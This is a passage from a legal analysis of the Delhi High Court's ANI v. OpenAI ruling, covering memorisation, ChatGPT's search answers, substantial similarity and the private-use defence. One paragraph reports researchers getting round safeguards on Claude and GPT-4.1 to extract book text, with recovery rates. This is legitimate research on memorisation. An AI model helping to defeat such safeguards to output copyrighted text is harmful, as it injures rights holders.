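ANI's best argument was that its business model makes verbatim reproduction of its reports more likely. According to ANI's submissions, as recorded by the Delhi High Court, OpenAI accepts that verbatim reproduction happens when the same content appears repeatedly in the training data through multiple sources. ANI pointed out that its reports appear on the websites of leading news publications. Research on repetition supports the inference that ANI's reports are more likely to be reproduced than text that appears once, but ANI still needed an example of its own work being reproduced.

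ANI also argued that "detokenisation" turns training data back into readable text, so the whole process amounts to reproduction. This misunderstands detokenisation, which only converts a model's output tokens into words. It happens with every answer, including one that resembles nothing in the training data.

OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare glitch" that it was working to fix, and said ANI had not identified any instance involving ANI's works. It also said its models do not store the training data or consult it after pre-training. That may be true of the files, but a model can memorise a passage without storing the file it came from. Regurgitation could also be rare across all of ChatGPT's answers but more common with heavily syndicated text.

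OpenAI also argued that different users get different answers to the same prompt. Such variation is expected when many continuations are plausible. When a model has memorised a passage, one continuation is much more likely than the others, so variation in ordinary answers is weak evidence against memorisation.

Both amici were sceptical of ANI's broadest claim, that the models keep all their raw data. Ramanujan thought it untenable on a first view, because a model works from patterns and does not need a permanent copy. But he accepted that models sometimes memorise basic facts or unique pieces of information when they have too few examples to form a general pattern. He thought it possible that ChatGPT's models had memorised parts of ANI's works. If so, he argued, communicating those parts to the public would infringe copyright even if OpenAI never intended it.

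On memorisation, Justice Bansal repeated Ramanujan's doubts about full retention and his general point about unique information. He did not discuss whether the models had memorised parts of ANI's work. ANI does not need to prove that the models retain everything, because a model that has memorised one ANI report in a thousand has still retained that report's protected wording.

Scaria put more weight on how rarely memorisation appears in normal use. He submitted that models reproduce training material mostly when someone deliberately tries to extract it, and that most answers do not use an author's expression. This is more relevant to how often ChatGPT's users receive infringing text than to what the models contain, because a model may retain a passage that no ordinary user asks for.

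### The training dates

According to the judgment, training ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o, the two models that OpenAI said were available to ANI before it sued. The articles listed in the judgment date from 9 August to 30 September 2024. Both models had therefore finished training more than three months before ANI published the earliest of these articles.

The judgment gives inconsistent counts of the examples. It refers to nine illustrations in ANI's pleading, OpenAI counted 14 works, and the table of publication dates lists eight articles. The table probably omits the ninth illustration because that was a request for ANI's latest news, which ChatGPT answered with four separate stories. Adding those stories brings the total to 12, which leaves two of OpenAI's 14 works unexplained. The discrepancy does not affect the result, since OpenAI said all 14 appeared in August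 or September 2024 and the judge treated the sequence of dates as undisputed.

Justice Bansal inferred that ChatGPT had fetched the articles from the web when ANI asked about them. Srinivas and Vinu, who criticise other parts of the ruling, call the mismatch in dates "a clean, near-dispositive fact". It does dispose of the examples, which could not have tested memorisation whatever ChatGPT had answered. A perfect copy of a September 2024 article would have shown only that ChatGPT had found it online, and a poor copy would not have shown that the models had not memorised ANI's reports from 2019.

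The judge mostly respects this limit. He concludes that ANI could not make out a case of memorisation on these illustrations, and he calls the wider allegation, at best, a matter for trial. But in distinguishing a German case, he goes further and writes that "there cannot be any question of memorization" because training ended before ANI published the articles. That is correct only for the articles in the pleading. SCC Online's *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training* more accurately describes the outcome as ANI failing to establish memorisation. ANI had to make out a *prima facie* case, so the lack of evidence about older articles counted against it. ANI can still present that evidence at trial.

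A proper test would use articles that ANI published well before the relevant cut-off, preferably ones that many subscribers carried. The tester would have to turn off ChatGPT's search function, so that any matching text could come only from the model. The match would also have to be long. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual research standard as at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or come from the prompt. News is especially prone to false matches, since many outlets print the same quotations and official statements.

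The test would also need a control, meaning text the models cannot have memorised, such as ANI's articles from August and September 2024. If the models' output matched those articles as often as the older ones with search turned off, the matches would probably be coincidences. If it matched only the older articles, ANI would have good evidence of memorisation. OpenAI's records could also show which ANI reports were in the training data and how many copies there were, though ANI might need a court order to see those records.

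A negative result would be harder to interpret. Cooper distinguishes memorisation (what a model retains) from extraction (what someone can get it to produce), and notes that not all memorised text can be extracted. If repeated tests failed to produce ANI's articles, that would weaken ANI's claim that ChatGPT shows its articles to users more than its claim that the models retain them.

### The 0.03% figure and the passage about Llama

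The judge also quoted technical evidence on how often models memorise their training data, including a figure from Scaria's submissions, which cited 2023 work by the legal scholar Matthew Sag. When researchers deliberately tried to extract training data, they found memorisation in about 0.03% of sample images, mostly those with more than 100 copies in the training data.

The figure is a poor guide to ChatGPT because it concerns image generators, which differ from language models in training and output. It is also an average over the sample, and ANI argues that its reports are unusually likely to be memorised because so many sites carry them. The finding about images with more than 100 copies supports that argument. Even a very low rate could matter for a large archive, since 0.03% of a million articles would be 300.

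The other evidence is the quotation in paragraph 80, which discusses Meta and its Llama models. The judge rightly credited it to *Kadrey v. Meta* instead of *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the Delhi High Court's correction order. The quotation matches the American opinion apart from minor copying errors, such as "It is also post-trained its models" for "It also post-trained its models".

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Meta's expert tried to make the models regurgitate the books and never extracted more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The plaintiffs' expert extracted that many in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but testified that the model could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Justice Bansal concluded that even the plaintiffs' expert had extracted only insignificant amounts.

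That reading is fair for those books, but it doesn't transfer easily to ANI. The tests involved Meta's models rather than OpenAI's, and Meta had specifically trained them not to output memorised text. Fifty words and punctuation marks are also a tiny part of a novel but could be an eighth or more of a 300-word agency report. Researchers infer memorisation from passages of roughly that length, so the authors' result is evidence that Llama had retained some of the text.

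### How much text researchers have recovered

Measurements published since *Kadrey* show that the amount of text that can be recovered varies greatly between models and between texts. Cooper describes earlier work in which researchers recovered all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B. That model belongs to the same family as those in *Kadrey*, so the modest results for the thirteen authors do not establish a general limit on what Llama models retain.

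Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. Their best results for the same Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
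| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

These results are for one famous book, which the researchers chose because they already knew Llama had memorised much of it. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. A model may be much less likely to memorise a news report with a few dozen copies online than to memorise Harry Potter.

The low figure of 4.0% for GPT-4.1 helps OpenAI, but it may understate how much the model memorised. It partly reflects OpenAI's safeguards, because GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers also had to get round safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two models. Effective safeguards protect publishers by keeping copies out of ChatGPT's answers, but any memorised text remains in the model.

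*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported much higher figures. It tested GPT-4o (one of the models in ANI's suit), Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books after giving each model further training, and reported that the altered models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this measurement is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, pools them over a vast amount of generated text, and uses prompts that may give away some of the wording. The study also lacks the control experiments that would show how many matches are coincidences.

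Cooper's objections seem right, and the 85–90% figure is unsuitable as an estimate of what GPT-4o memorised. But Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words for some books, are genuine. Cooper also describes a separate experiment in which researchers recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from an altered version of ChatGPT. This is closer to ANI's case because it involves news text and an OpenAI model. The result makes it plausible that ChatGPT memorised some ANI reports, but neither experiment tested ANI's articles or the public version of ChatGPT.

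### The German ruling on song lyrics

ANI's best foreign precedent was *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which the Regional Court of Munich decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a music-rights society, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics by nine well-known German authors and reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions. According to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

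The German case involved the same generation of models as ANI's. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o. The court held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, so infringement could occur before anyone prompted the model. It ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany.

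Justice Bansal distinguished the German ruling because the evidence was different. GEMA had excluded ChatGPT's online search function, and the exact lyrics still appeared. ANI's examples dated from after the training cut-offs and probably came from the web. This difference is a sound reason not to treat the German finding as proof that the models memorised ANI's articles. Song lyrics are also particularly easy to memorise because they are short and appear on many websites in nearly identical form.

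He also relied on a difference in the prompts. The Munich court had found that simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, whereas ANI used detailed and repeated prompts, one of them asking for what someone had said "exactly". Justice Bansal called these adversarial. This difference helps show whether ordinary users are likely to receive copies. It matters much less for memorisation, because a model cannot reproduce a long passage it has not retained, unless the prompt supplies the words or the system finds them online.

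The German ruling weakens the more general argument that OpenAI's models learn only patterns and keep no expression. The court found complete lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the same models could in principle contain passages from ANI's reports. ANI could then argue that the model is a copy under Section 14. Justice Bansal did not have to decide that point because he found no memorisation on the evidence before him.

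The Munich judgment is not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, described it as still under appeal on 31 July 2026, and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics. It also notes that the court referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was due to clarify some of the same questions of interpretation. If the judgment is reversed on the law, ANI would lose its main authority for treating a model as a copy, but the finding that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics without searching the web could still stand.

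## Whether ChatGPT's search answers copied ANI's articles

After rejecting the claim of memorisation, Justice Bansal compared the wording of ChatGPT's answers with that of ANI's articles and found, *prima facie*, that they were not substantially similar. He examined only two of ANI's nine examples, and his reasoning is weakest on ANI's English translation of an interview.

### What the court decided about retrieval

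The judge at first attributed the answers to RAG tentatively, describing them as "in the nature of live links, perhaps reflecting RAG technique", but by the end of the judgment he did so without qualification. The training dates support this attribution. He also assumed that the text came from ANI's own website, which is less certain because ANI's subscribers publish the same reports.

He also wrote that ANI had not pleaded infringement through RAG in its plaint, the document that opens an Indian suit. Ramanujan, one of the amici, had made the same point and wanted to leave the question for trial. ANI had based its written case on memorisation and raised the search function in oral argument. SpicyIP dates that argument to 20 March 2026, a week before the judge reserved his decision. Yet the Delhi High Court concludes that ChatGPT's RAG outputs do not infringe, because they are not substantially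 similar to ANI's works.

Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* reconciles the two statements by reading the judge as having decided only that these particular answers did not infringe, leaving open whether RAG outputs as a category can. This reading works for the wording of the answers, because comparing two texts gives the same result however ChatGPT produced the second one.

But retrieval also makes copies that such a comparison cannot reveal. The system may fetch the whole article for the model even if the answer only loosely paraphrases it. Section 14 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to store a work electronically, and the judge's fair dealing finding does not help OpenAI here because it concerns storage for training. OpenAI could instead rely on Section 52(1)(c), which allows transient or incidental storage for providing links or access unless the owner has expressly prohibited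 it. ANI might answer that it expressly prohibited such storage when it objected to OpenAI in 2024. The dispute over foreign servers would also apply if the system made these copies abroad.

*OpenAI ruling shifts India's AI copyright fight from training to outputs* (Patel, 2026) predicts that Indian cases will focus mainly on outputs because the ruling treats training as potentially lawful. A publisher that included retrieval in its original claim would raise questions that Justice Bansal did not answer. ANI could try to add retrieval to its case by amending its plaint, which Indian courts allow more readily before a trial begins.

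### The test for copying a news report

*R.G. Anand*, the case about a play and a film, is also the leading Indian authority on how to tell whether one work copies another. The Supreme Court's test, as Justice Bansal applied it, has roughly three steps:

1. Set aside the ideas, themes and facts, which anyone may use.
2. Ask whether the remaining similarities concern fundamental or substantial aspects of the way the author expressed them.
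3. Ask whether someone who has read both works would get an "unmistakable impression" that the later one is a copy.

A literal imitation with small changes still infringes copyright. But broad differences between the works count against infringement, and the plaintiff must prove copying with "clear and cogent evidence."

The standard of originality, which comes from *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, determines how much of a news report belongs to the agency. A law publisher had sued companies that sold its edited versions of Supreme Court judgments on CD-ROM. Anyone may republish the judgments themselves, so the publisher could claim only what its editors had added. The Supreme Court rejected the older "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which labour alone could earn copyright. It required more than trivial "skill and judgment", a standard it took from a Canadian case. Under *Modak*,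 ANI therefore gains no right over a fact by spending money to gather it.

ANI relied on *Walter v. Lane* (1900), in which the House of Lords held that journalists who took down and published a public speech had copyright in their reports of it, although the words were the speaker's. OpenAI replied that English copyright law at the time did not require originality. Justice Bansal declined to follow the case because it based copyright on labour, an approach the Supreme Court had already rejected in *Modak*. This makes it hard for ANI to claim copyright in a quotation that its reporter merely transcribed.

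Scaria, the other amicus, added an argument based on the merger doctrine. If a fact can be stated in only a few ways, protecting one of them would in effect give its author control of the fact, so the law does not protect the wording. The Delhi High Court's Division Bench had explained the doctrine in *B.D. Bhandari* with an American case about a jewelled bee pin, which can be made in only a limited number of ways. Scaria submitted that news should therefore get thin protection or none.

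There are few ways to write that a court granted a politician bail, but many ways to write a 600-word account of the hearing. Justice Bansal described the doctrine but did not say which of ANI's sentences it covered. He held more generally that a plaintiff must show greater similarity for news than for works such as song lyrics, because the purpose of a news article is to report actual events.

He also insisted on comparing works as a whole, citing *R.G. Anand* and a Bombay High Court decision, *Star India v. Leo Burnett*. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, notes that the output claim failed when the court compared complete works rather than fragments. Comparing whole works stops a plaintiff from relying on a few matching phrases and leaving out everything that differs. If a court applied this test strictly, though, a chatbot could copy the opening paragraph of every long report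 word for word without infringing, since one paragraph is a small share of each article.

Section 14 does not seem to allow that result, because it protects a work "or any substantial part thereof". *Leo Burnett* also gives it less support than it appears to, because in the passage Justice Bansal quotes, the Bombay judge expressly declined to consider whether copying one striking scene could amount to substantial copying of a film. It would be better for a court to judge how important the copied part is to the whole article, without requiring the defendant to have copied most of it.

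### The interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother

The only example ANI argued orally came from the 2024 Olympics, where the Indian javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra won silver behind Arshad Nadeem of Pakistan. Chopra's mother praised Nadeem in a Hindi interview, and ANI published an English translation of her remarks.

ANI first asked ChatGPT, "What did Neeraj Chopra's mother tell the media about the Pakistani gold medallist?" The answer summarized her remarks and added some commentary. Justice Bansal found its wording "quite dissimilar" to ANI's, and said the two resembled each other because they described the same interview.

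ANI then wrote, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said." This time ChatGPT produced a quotation. The judge found that part of it matched the quotation in ANI's article, but that ChatGPT had put it in its own context and added a paragraph of explanation not in ANI's report. He also noted that the original article was much longer than the extract in ANI's plaint, and that ChatGPT had not reproduced the rest.

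The request hardly fits the definition of adversarial prompts that he took from a technical paper, "carefully designed inputs that manipulate model outputs", because someone checking a quotation would ask much the same thing. The prompt also has little bearing on whether the answer is a copy, although it may affect who is responsible for the copy. Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* reports that in the German case over song lyrics, the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the copies, not the user, because simple prompts do not transfer liability.

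The judge held that ANI could not claim copyright in the quotation, the only part left to consider. Under Section 17(cc) of the Copyright Act, a person who delivers an address or speech in public is the first owner of the copyright in it. An interview is not obviously a public address, so he applied the section's "underlying principle" and treated Chopra's mother as the owner of her words. He added that she also owned the right to translate them, and that ANI had produced nothing to show that she had assigned ownership to it.

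At the hearing on 22 April 2025, the court asked whether someone else may reproduce excerpts from an exclusive interview, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The ruling suggests that exclusivity does not help ANI much, because an agency does not own what an interviewee said just because it was the only one to get the interview. ANI's contracts with its staff cannot change this, since a reporter cannot sign away an interviewee's rights.

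### Whether ANI owns its English translation

Section 17(cc) defeats a claim to what Chopra's mother said in Hindi, but not a claim to the English translation. The owner of a text can decide who may translate it, but the translation is a separate work with its own author. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to protect translations as original works without affecting the rights in the original text. India is a member, and Justice Bansal relies on the convention elsewhere in the judgment.

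A translator also seems to meet the *Modak* standard. In that case, the Supreme Court protected some of the law publisher's decisions about how to divide judgments into paragraphs. Turning spoken Hindi into readable English requires at least as much skill and judgment. Translating also distinguishes ANI from the reporters in *Walter v. Lane*, who wrote down someone else's words in the same language.

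ANI needed permission from Chopra's mother to translate her words, and she probably gave it by speaking to a news agency that publishes in English. It did not need an assignment from her to own the translation. The judge appears to have treated her right to authorise a translation and ANI's copyright in the translation it made as the same thing.

ANI added to the confusion by arguing that OpenAI had infringed its "exclusive right to translate". If ChatGPT copied ANI's English text, it did not translate anything, and ANI should have argued instead that ChatGPT had reproduced its translation. ANI would also have to show that the English text came from its article, because ChatGPT might have found another outlet's version or translated the Hindi itself.

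Even then, ANI could easily lose on this example. ChatGPT repeated only part of a quotation, and the merger doctrine could leave ANI's wording unprotected because a plain spoken sentence may have only a few faithful translations. But the judge gave a different reason, and these two would not defeat a claim over a long translated interview. The difference matters to ANI because so much of its copy is quotation. Seven of the eight headlines listed in the judgment contain quoted words.

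### The request for ANI's latest news

ANI did not argue its other examples orally, and Justice Bansal declined to examine them. OpenAI's counsel gave him a note arguing that none of ChatGPT's answers was identical or substantially similar to an ANI article, and ANI did not rebut it. The judge still discussed one more example, in which ANI had asked ChatGPT for the latest updates from ANI's website.

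ChatGPT returned four one-sentence items, named ANI as the source and suggested visiting its site. The judge compared the items with ANI's headlines and found even the titles "substantially different". For example, ANI had written "Indian indices opened in green after ease in US inflation", while ChatGPT wrote that Indian stock markets had opened positively. The closest match was in an item about the Bangalore metro, where both texts had "44.65 km with 31 stations", but these are facts, which ANI cannot own.

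The result looks correct for four single sentences. The comparison was incomplete, however, because ChatGPT's sentences were summaries, and any copied wording would most likely have come from the body of each article. The stock market item also included a global rally in share prices, which was not in ANI's headline, so ChatGPT had probably drawn on more than the headline. ANI had filed the full stories, but the judgment sets out only their titles.

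### Whether a live answer communicates the work to the public

Copyright owners in India also have the exclusive right to communicate a work to the public. Section 2(ff) defines this as making the work available for the public to see, hear or otherwise enjoy, other than by issuing physical copies. The definition applies even if nobody actually sees or hears the work, or if people receive it at times and places they choose individually. It could therefore cover a chatbot that answers one user at a time.

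Srinivas and Vinu argue that this right may give publishers a better claim against RAG than the reproduction right does. A plaintiff would have to prove only that ChatGPT made the article accessible, not that OpenAI stored or copied it, so the training dates would be irrelevant. They say Justice Bansal noted the issue but left it undecided because ANI had not properly pleaded it, and they expect it to come up again.

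The judge listed communication to the public among ANI's rights and recorded ANI's complaint that ChatGPT communicated its works. For both rights, he asked only whether ChatGPT's wording was materially similar to ANI's. He found that it was not, so he had no reason to discuss communication separately. TechnoLlama reports that he said RAG could be a communication to the public, but the passages on RAG contain no such comment.

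His single question is well justified, because the right is to communicate "the work", and a work consists of protected expression. An answer that gives only an article's facts in new words does not make the article available, just as telling a friend what was in the newspaper does not. SpicyIP's April 2026 post defends the search function on these grounds and calls the result "legitimate competition". *TechnoLlama* also takes the view that RAG is not communication to the public.

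The SpicyIP post goes further and argues that retrieval uses only unprotected elements, because the system converts documents into vectors. The system uses those vectors to find relevant pages, but it then typically gives the model the pages' actual text, and the model can repeat as much of that text as its instructions and safeguards allow. Each answer therefore has to be checked individually to see whether it contains only facts.

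The communication claim would be much stronger if an answer reproduced several paragraphs of an ANI article. The Munich court treated ChatGPT's output of song lyrics as making the lyrics available to the public. But those answers contained the lyrics themselves, so the ruling does not help a publisher complaining about a summary.

### American and European cases on news summaries

ANI cited two American decisions to show that a company may infringe by repackaging news. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater, a monitoring service, scraped news articles and sent excerpts to paying subscribers. The New York court rejected its fair use defence. Justice Bansal distinguished the case because it involved no language model and because Meltwater had copied the text of 33 articles verbatim, whereas he had found no substantial reproduction of ANI's work.

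Verbatim copying does differ from paraphrase, but Meltwater sent its subscribers excerpts, which fits poorly with a strict comparison of whole works. The same is true of two European cases that ANI's side cited: an English case against the same company over headlines and extracts, and *Infopaq*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract could infringe if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Justice Bansal distinguished both because they involved verbatim extracts.

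*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is closer to ANI's case. American news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, a developer of language models, over answers it produced with RAG. In November 2025, the court refused Cohere's request to dismiss part of the suit. ANI relied on the court's holding that "substitutive summaries", which readers might use in place of the article, could infringe copyright.

Justice Bansal gave two reasons for not following the American court's refusal to dismiss the publishers' claim against Cohere. First, that court was deciding only whether the claim could proceed, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Second, the publishers had supplied 75 examples, 50 of them allegedly verbatim. The first reason is sound, because ANI needed evidence and the publishers did not yet need any. The second does not address the holding ANI had cited, which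 was about summaries. The refusal to dismiss appears to be the latest reported ruling on the summaries, so whether they infringed remains undecided.

The main European case on RAG is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises that court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

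The Advocate General recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. On retrieval, he advised that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances when it uses press articles to answer questions. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) identifies those circumstances as answers that let readers skip the article and scraping that gets past a paywall. Facts remain free to use, and the paywall argument would not help ANI because its website is free to read.

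*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the technical copies made during retrieval separately from the answer the user sees. Szpunar considers that the law may restrict or permit those copies, depending on the circumstances. ANI could use this distinction, which the Delhi ruling does not make, to argue that a finding about ChatGPT's wording does not settle whether OpenAI infringed by fetching the articles.

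ANI could not simply apply the rest of the opinion to its own case, because Like Company relies on a special EU right that gives press publishers control over online uses of their publications. India has no equivalent. The opinion is also not binding, and EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) reports that the EU judges have yet to rule.

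## Whether training is "private or personal use, including research"

The training claim concerns the copies of ANI's articles that OpenAI made to train its models. Justice Bansal held, *prima facie*, that only the copyright owner may ordinarily make such copies, but that OpenAI had a defence because it made them for "private or personal use, including research". This finding matters more to other AI developers than any other part of the ruling, and ANI is asking the Division Bench to overturn it.

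### Whether a training copy is a reproduction

According to Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model*, OpenAI first argued that a developer does not infringe Section 14 by taking an article from a legitimate source, such as an open website. It raised fair dealing as a defence in case that argument failed.

The first argument rests on the theory of "non-expressive use". OpenAI told the court that training uses only things nobody owns, such as grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns. It said the stored text is not meant for people to read, compared the vectors derived from it to a dictionary, and called the stored copy an intermediate step. Scaria took the same view. He also read "storing" in Section 14(a)(i) as describing one way of reproducing a work, so storage alone would not infringe.

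ANI replied that training uses its expression, not the facts it reports. It added that OpenAI does not separate the expressive parts of an article from the rest before training a model on it. The DNPA argued that the Copyright Act does not distinguish between expressive and non-expressive uses. It also quoted a remark in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case on AI training, that the books Anthropic used "were chosen for their expressive qualities".

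ANI has the better account of how training works. The training algorithm adjusts the model to better predict the author's words, and the choice and order of those words are expression. Most of what the model retains may well be general patterns, but it can learn them only by processing the author's sentences, so "non-expressive" describes the result of training better than the process.

Justice Bansal did not have to settle this, because the reproduction right in Section 14(a)(i) expressly includes electronic storage. The provision does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage, and he held that the reason for storing a work is irrelevant to infringement under Section 51. OpenAI had admitted in its written submissions that it stored ANI's works at least temporarily. That storage was infringement unless Section 52 protected it. Ramanujan had argued for much the same result, adding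 that deleting the files after training would not undo the copying.

This seems right. Parliament added the words about electronic storage to Section 14 in 1994 to extend the right to digital copies, so reading the section in light of its purpose, as OpenAI wanted, doesn't seem to help OpenAI. OpenAI's point about patterns is more relevant to whether the copying was for research, or was fair, than to whether it happened.

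The finding covers only the stored text. ANI also claimed that the tokens and vectors are further copies or adaptations of its articles. Ramanujan thought the court could decide that only after a trial, and the judge did not rule on it separately. The question could become important because the judge later found that OpenAI's use was "private" on the assumption that the copies stay in a closed system. If ANI proved that a model contains copies of its articles, OpenAI would have to explain how a model that serves the public is a closed system.

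All the articles ANI had put forward as examples were published after training ended, and the Delhi High Court noted that the plaint therefore gave "no factual foundation" for finding infringement through training. Justice Bansal still considered the fair dealing defence, but only because OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works.

The judge relied on fair dealing rather than the exceptions for "transient or incidental" storage, which might seem to cover copies that a developer later deletes. Ramanujan and the Indian Music Industry both said those exceptions did not apply. Before the ruling, Mahajan had also argued in *ANI v. Open AI* that such an exception might not suit how language models process and store data.

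### Section 52 as a user's right

Section 14 grants the owner's rights "subject to the provisions of this Act", and Section 52 lists acts that "shall not constitute an infringement". ANI argued that Section 52 is an exception to copyright and that courts should read it narrowly. Justice Bansal held that the section "independently defines the rights/privileges of a user". He regarded it as part of the balance the Act strikes between owners and the public, so he read it broadly.

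He relied on *Narendera Publishing* (2008), in which a publisher of academic textbooks sued the sellers of guidebooks that quoted from the textbooks. In that case, another Delhi judge called for "a liberal construction" of Section 52, and a Division Bench left that reasoning in place when it decided the appeal in *B.D. Bhandari* (2011). He also relied on *CCH Canadian* (2004), the case from which India took its "skill and judgment" standard of originality. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *CCH* that fair dealing is a user's right, which courts must not interpret restrictively.

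*From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) credits Scaria with the framework for the court's analysis and *CCH* with its legal foundation. SpicyIP also welcomes the language of user rights. Earlier Delhi decisions read Section 52 as protecting freedom of expression, and this ruling goes further by recognising user rights within copyright law itself.

Ramanujan disagreed, citing *B.D. Bhandari* as authority that Section 52 is an exception. The remark in that case that "all the cases of fair dealing are infringements", which Justice Bansal quotes, gives Ramanujan some support. But whether Section 52 is called an exception probably matters less than he suggests, because a generous reading can settle what an ambiguous purpose covers but cannot add a purpose to the list. Ramanujan and the Federation of Indian Publishers both pointed out that Section 52 introduces its list with "namely", which makes the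 list exhaustive, and the judge assumes the same in his own purpose test.

Much therefore depends on the words of the first listed purpose, which Parliament has changed twice.

| Year | First purpose in Section 52(1)(a) | Related change |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | "research or private study" | Original Act |
| 1994 | "private use, including research" | The reproduction right now includes electronic storage |
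| 2012 | "private or personal use, including research" | A new Explanation protects electronic storage for the listed purposes |

Justice Bansal read the clause's history as a steady widening. The notes to the 1994 bill support him, because they warned that an unduly narrow interpretation of "private study" might lead to harassment of the public. But Chaitanya Kumar Verma, an in-house lawyer at a venture capital fund, thinks Parliament was protecting ordinary people who make casual copies, and that the addition of "personal" in 2012 reinforced this (*Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, Bar and Bench). Both accounts fit the record, because Parliament clearly wanted a wider clause, but its concern about harassment of the public is little evidence of whether it meant to cover companies.

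The 1994 amendment also makes it harder to rely on *CCH*. The judge described the Canadian provision as equivalent to India's, but it lists research as a separate purpose, as India's did until 1994. That is why the Canadian court could say that research is "not limited to non-commercial or private contexts". India's present clause mentions research only as part of private or personal use. The Indian Music Industry argued that "including" is therefore a limit, and that research must itself be private.

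It would be odd if an amendment meant to widen the clause had narrowed the protection for research, and courts usually read "including" as expanding a phrase. But the grammar supports the Indian Music Industry's reading. Justice Bansal avoided the problem by finding that OpenAI's training was both private and research. If the Division Bench rejected the finding that it was private, it would have to decide whether being research is enough.

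### Whether commercial use is excluded

ANI's most direct objection was that OpenAI is a business that copied ANI's articles to make money. Justice Bansal answered that Parliament excluded commercial use expressly when it wanted to, and did not do so in Section 52(1)(a). Section 52(1)(ad), for example, allows copies of a computer program for "non-commercial personal use", and Section 52(1)(n) lets a "non-commercial public library" store works electronically.

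The Indian Music Industry and the DNPA wanted the court to limit Section 52(1)(a) to non-commercial use, as Section 52(1)(ad) is limited. But the difference in wording better supports OpenAI. If personal use were non-commercial by definition, Parliament would not have needed to write "non-commercial personal use" in Section 52(1)(ad).

The judge also considered the clause's other purposes. A critic may be paid for a review, and a news agency such as ANI sells its reports of current events, yet both can rely on fair dealing. In *Super Cassettes v. Hamar Television* (2010), a Delhi judge held that commercial use does not by itself make a dealing unfair. In *CCH*, the Canadian court held that lawyers who look up cases for paying clients are doing research.

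These comparisons show that fair dealing as a whole is open to businesses. They are less conclusive about the first purpose, because "private or personal" might exclude commercial use even without the word "non-commercial". Verma makes this argument by analogy to a restaurant, which cannot call its service a private dinner when it feeds 10,000 customers.

ANI's side also had two Indian precedents. In *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House* (1996), publishers printed a national school examinations board's past papers without a licence and argued that students would use them for research or private study. The Delhi High Court held that the defence is for the person doing the research, and that a publisher exploiting a book commercially cannot rely on its readers' research to claim it. In *Tips Industries v. Wynk Music* (2019), the Bombay High Court rejected a similar defence from a music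 streaming service whose subscribers listened privately.

Justice Bansal distinguished both cases because the defendants had supplied the works to other people. OpenAI uses ANI's articles internally and does not give its training data to anyone. Verma calls the difference a mere change of technology, since OpenAI also makes unauthorised copies to earn money from a large number of users. But Wynk's subscribers received the songs and the publishers' customers received the examination papers, whereas the judge found that ChatGPT's users do not receive ANI's articles. Copying a work to sell it is a different use from copying it to make something else. The distinction is therefore a good one as long as that finding holds, but evidence of regurgitation would weaken it.

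ANI also cited *B.D. Bhandari*, where the Division Bench wrote that commercial exploitation takes a use outside "fair use". The judge replied that the bench was discussing a different exception, for teachers and pupils, and had found the guidebooks in that case lawful even though the defendants sold them.

SpicyIP infers that a commercial purpose is now effectively irrelevant to fair dealing, which would make Indian law more generous on this point than American law. Justice Bansal held only that a commercial purpose does not disqualify a defendant. At the fairness stage, he still asked whether OpenAI's use would compete with ANI and damage its business.

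### Whether the copy must come from a lawful source

The Explanation that Parliament added in 2012 protects "the storing of any work in any electronic medium" for the clause's purposes. It then mentions "the incidental storage of any computer programme", followed by "which is not itself an infringing copy". The parties disagreed about what that last phrase applies to.

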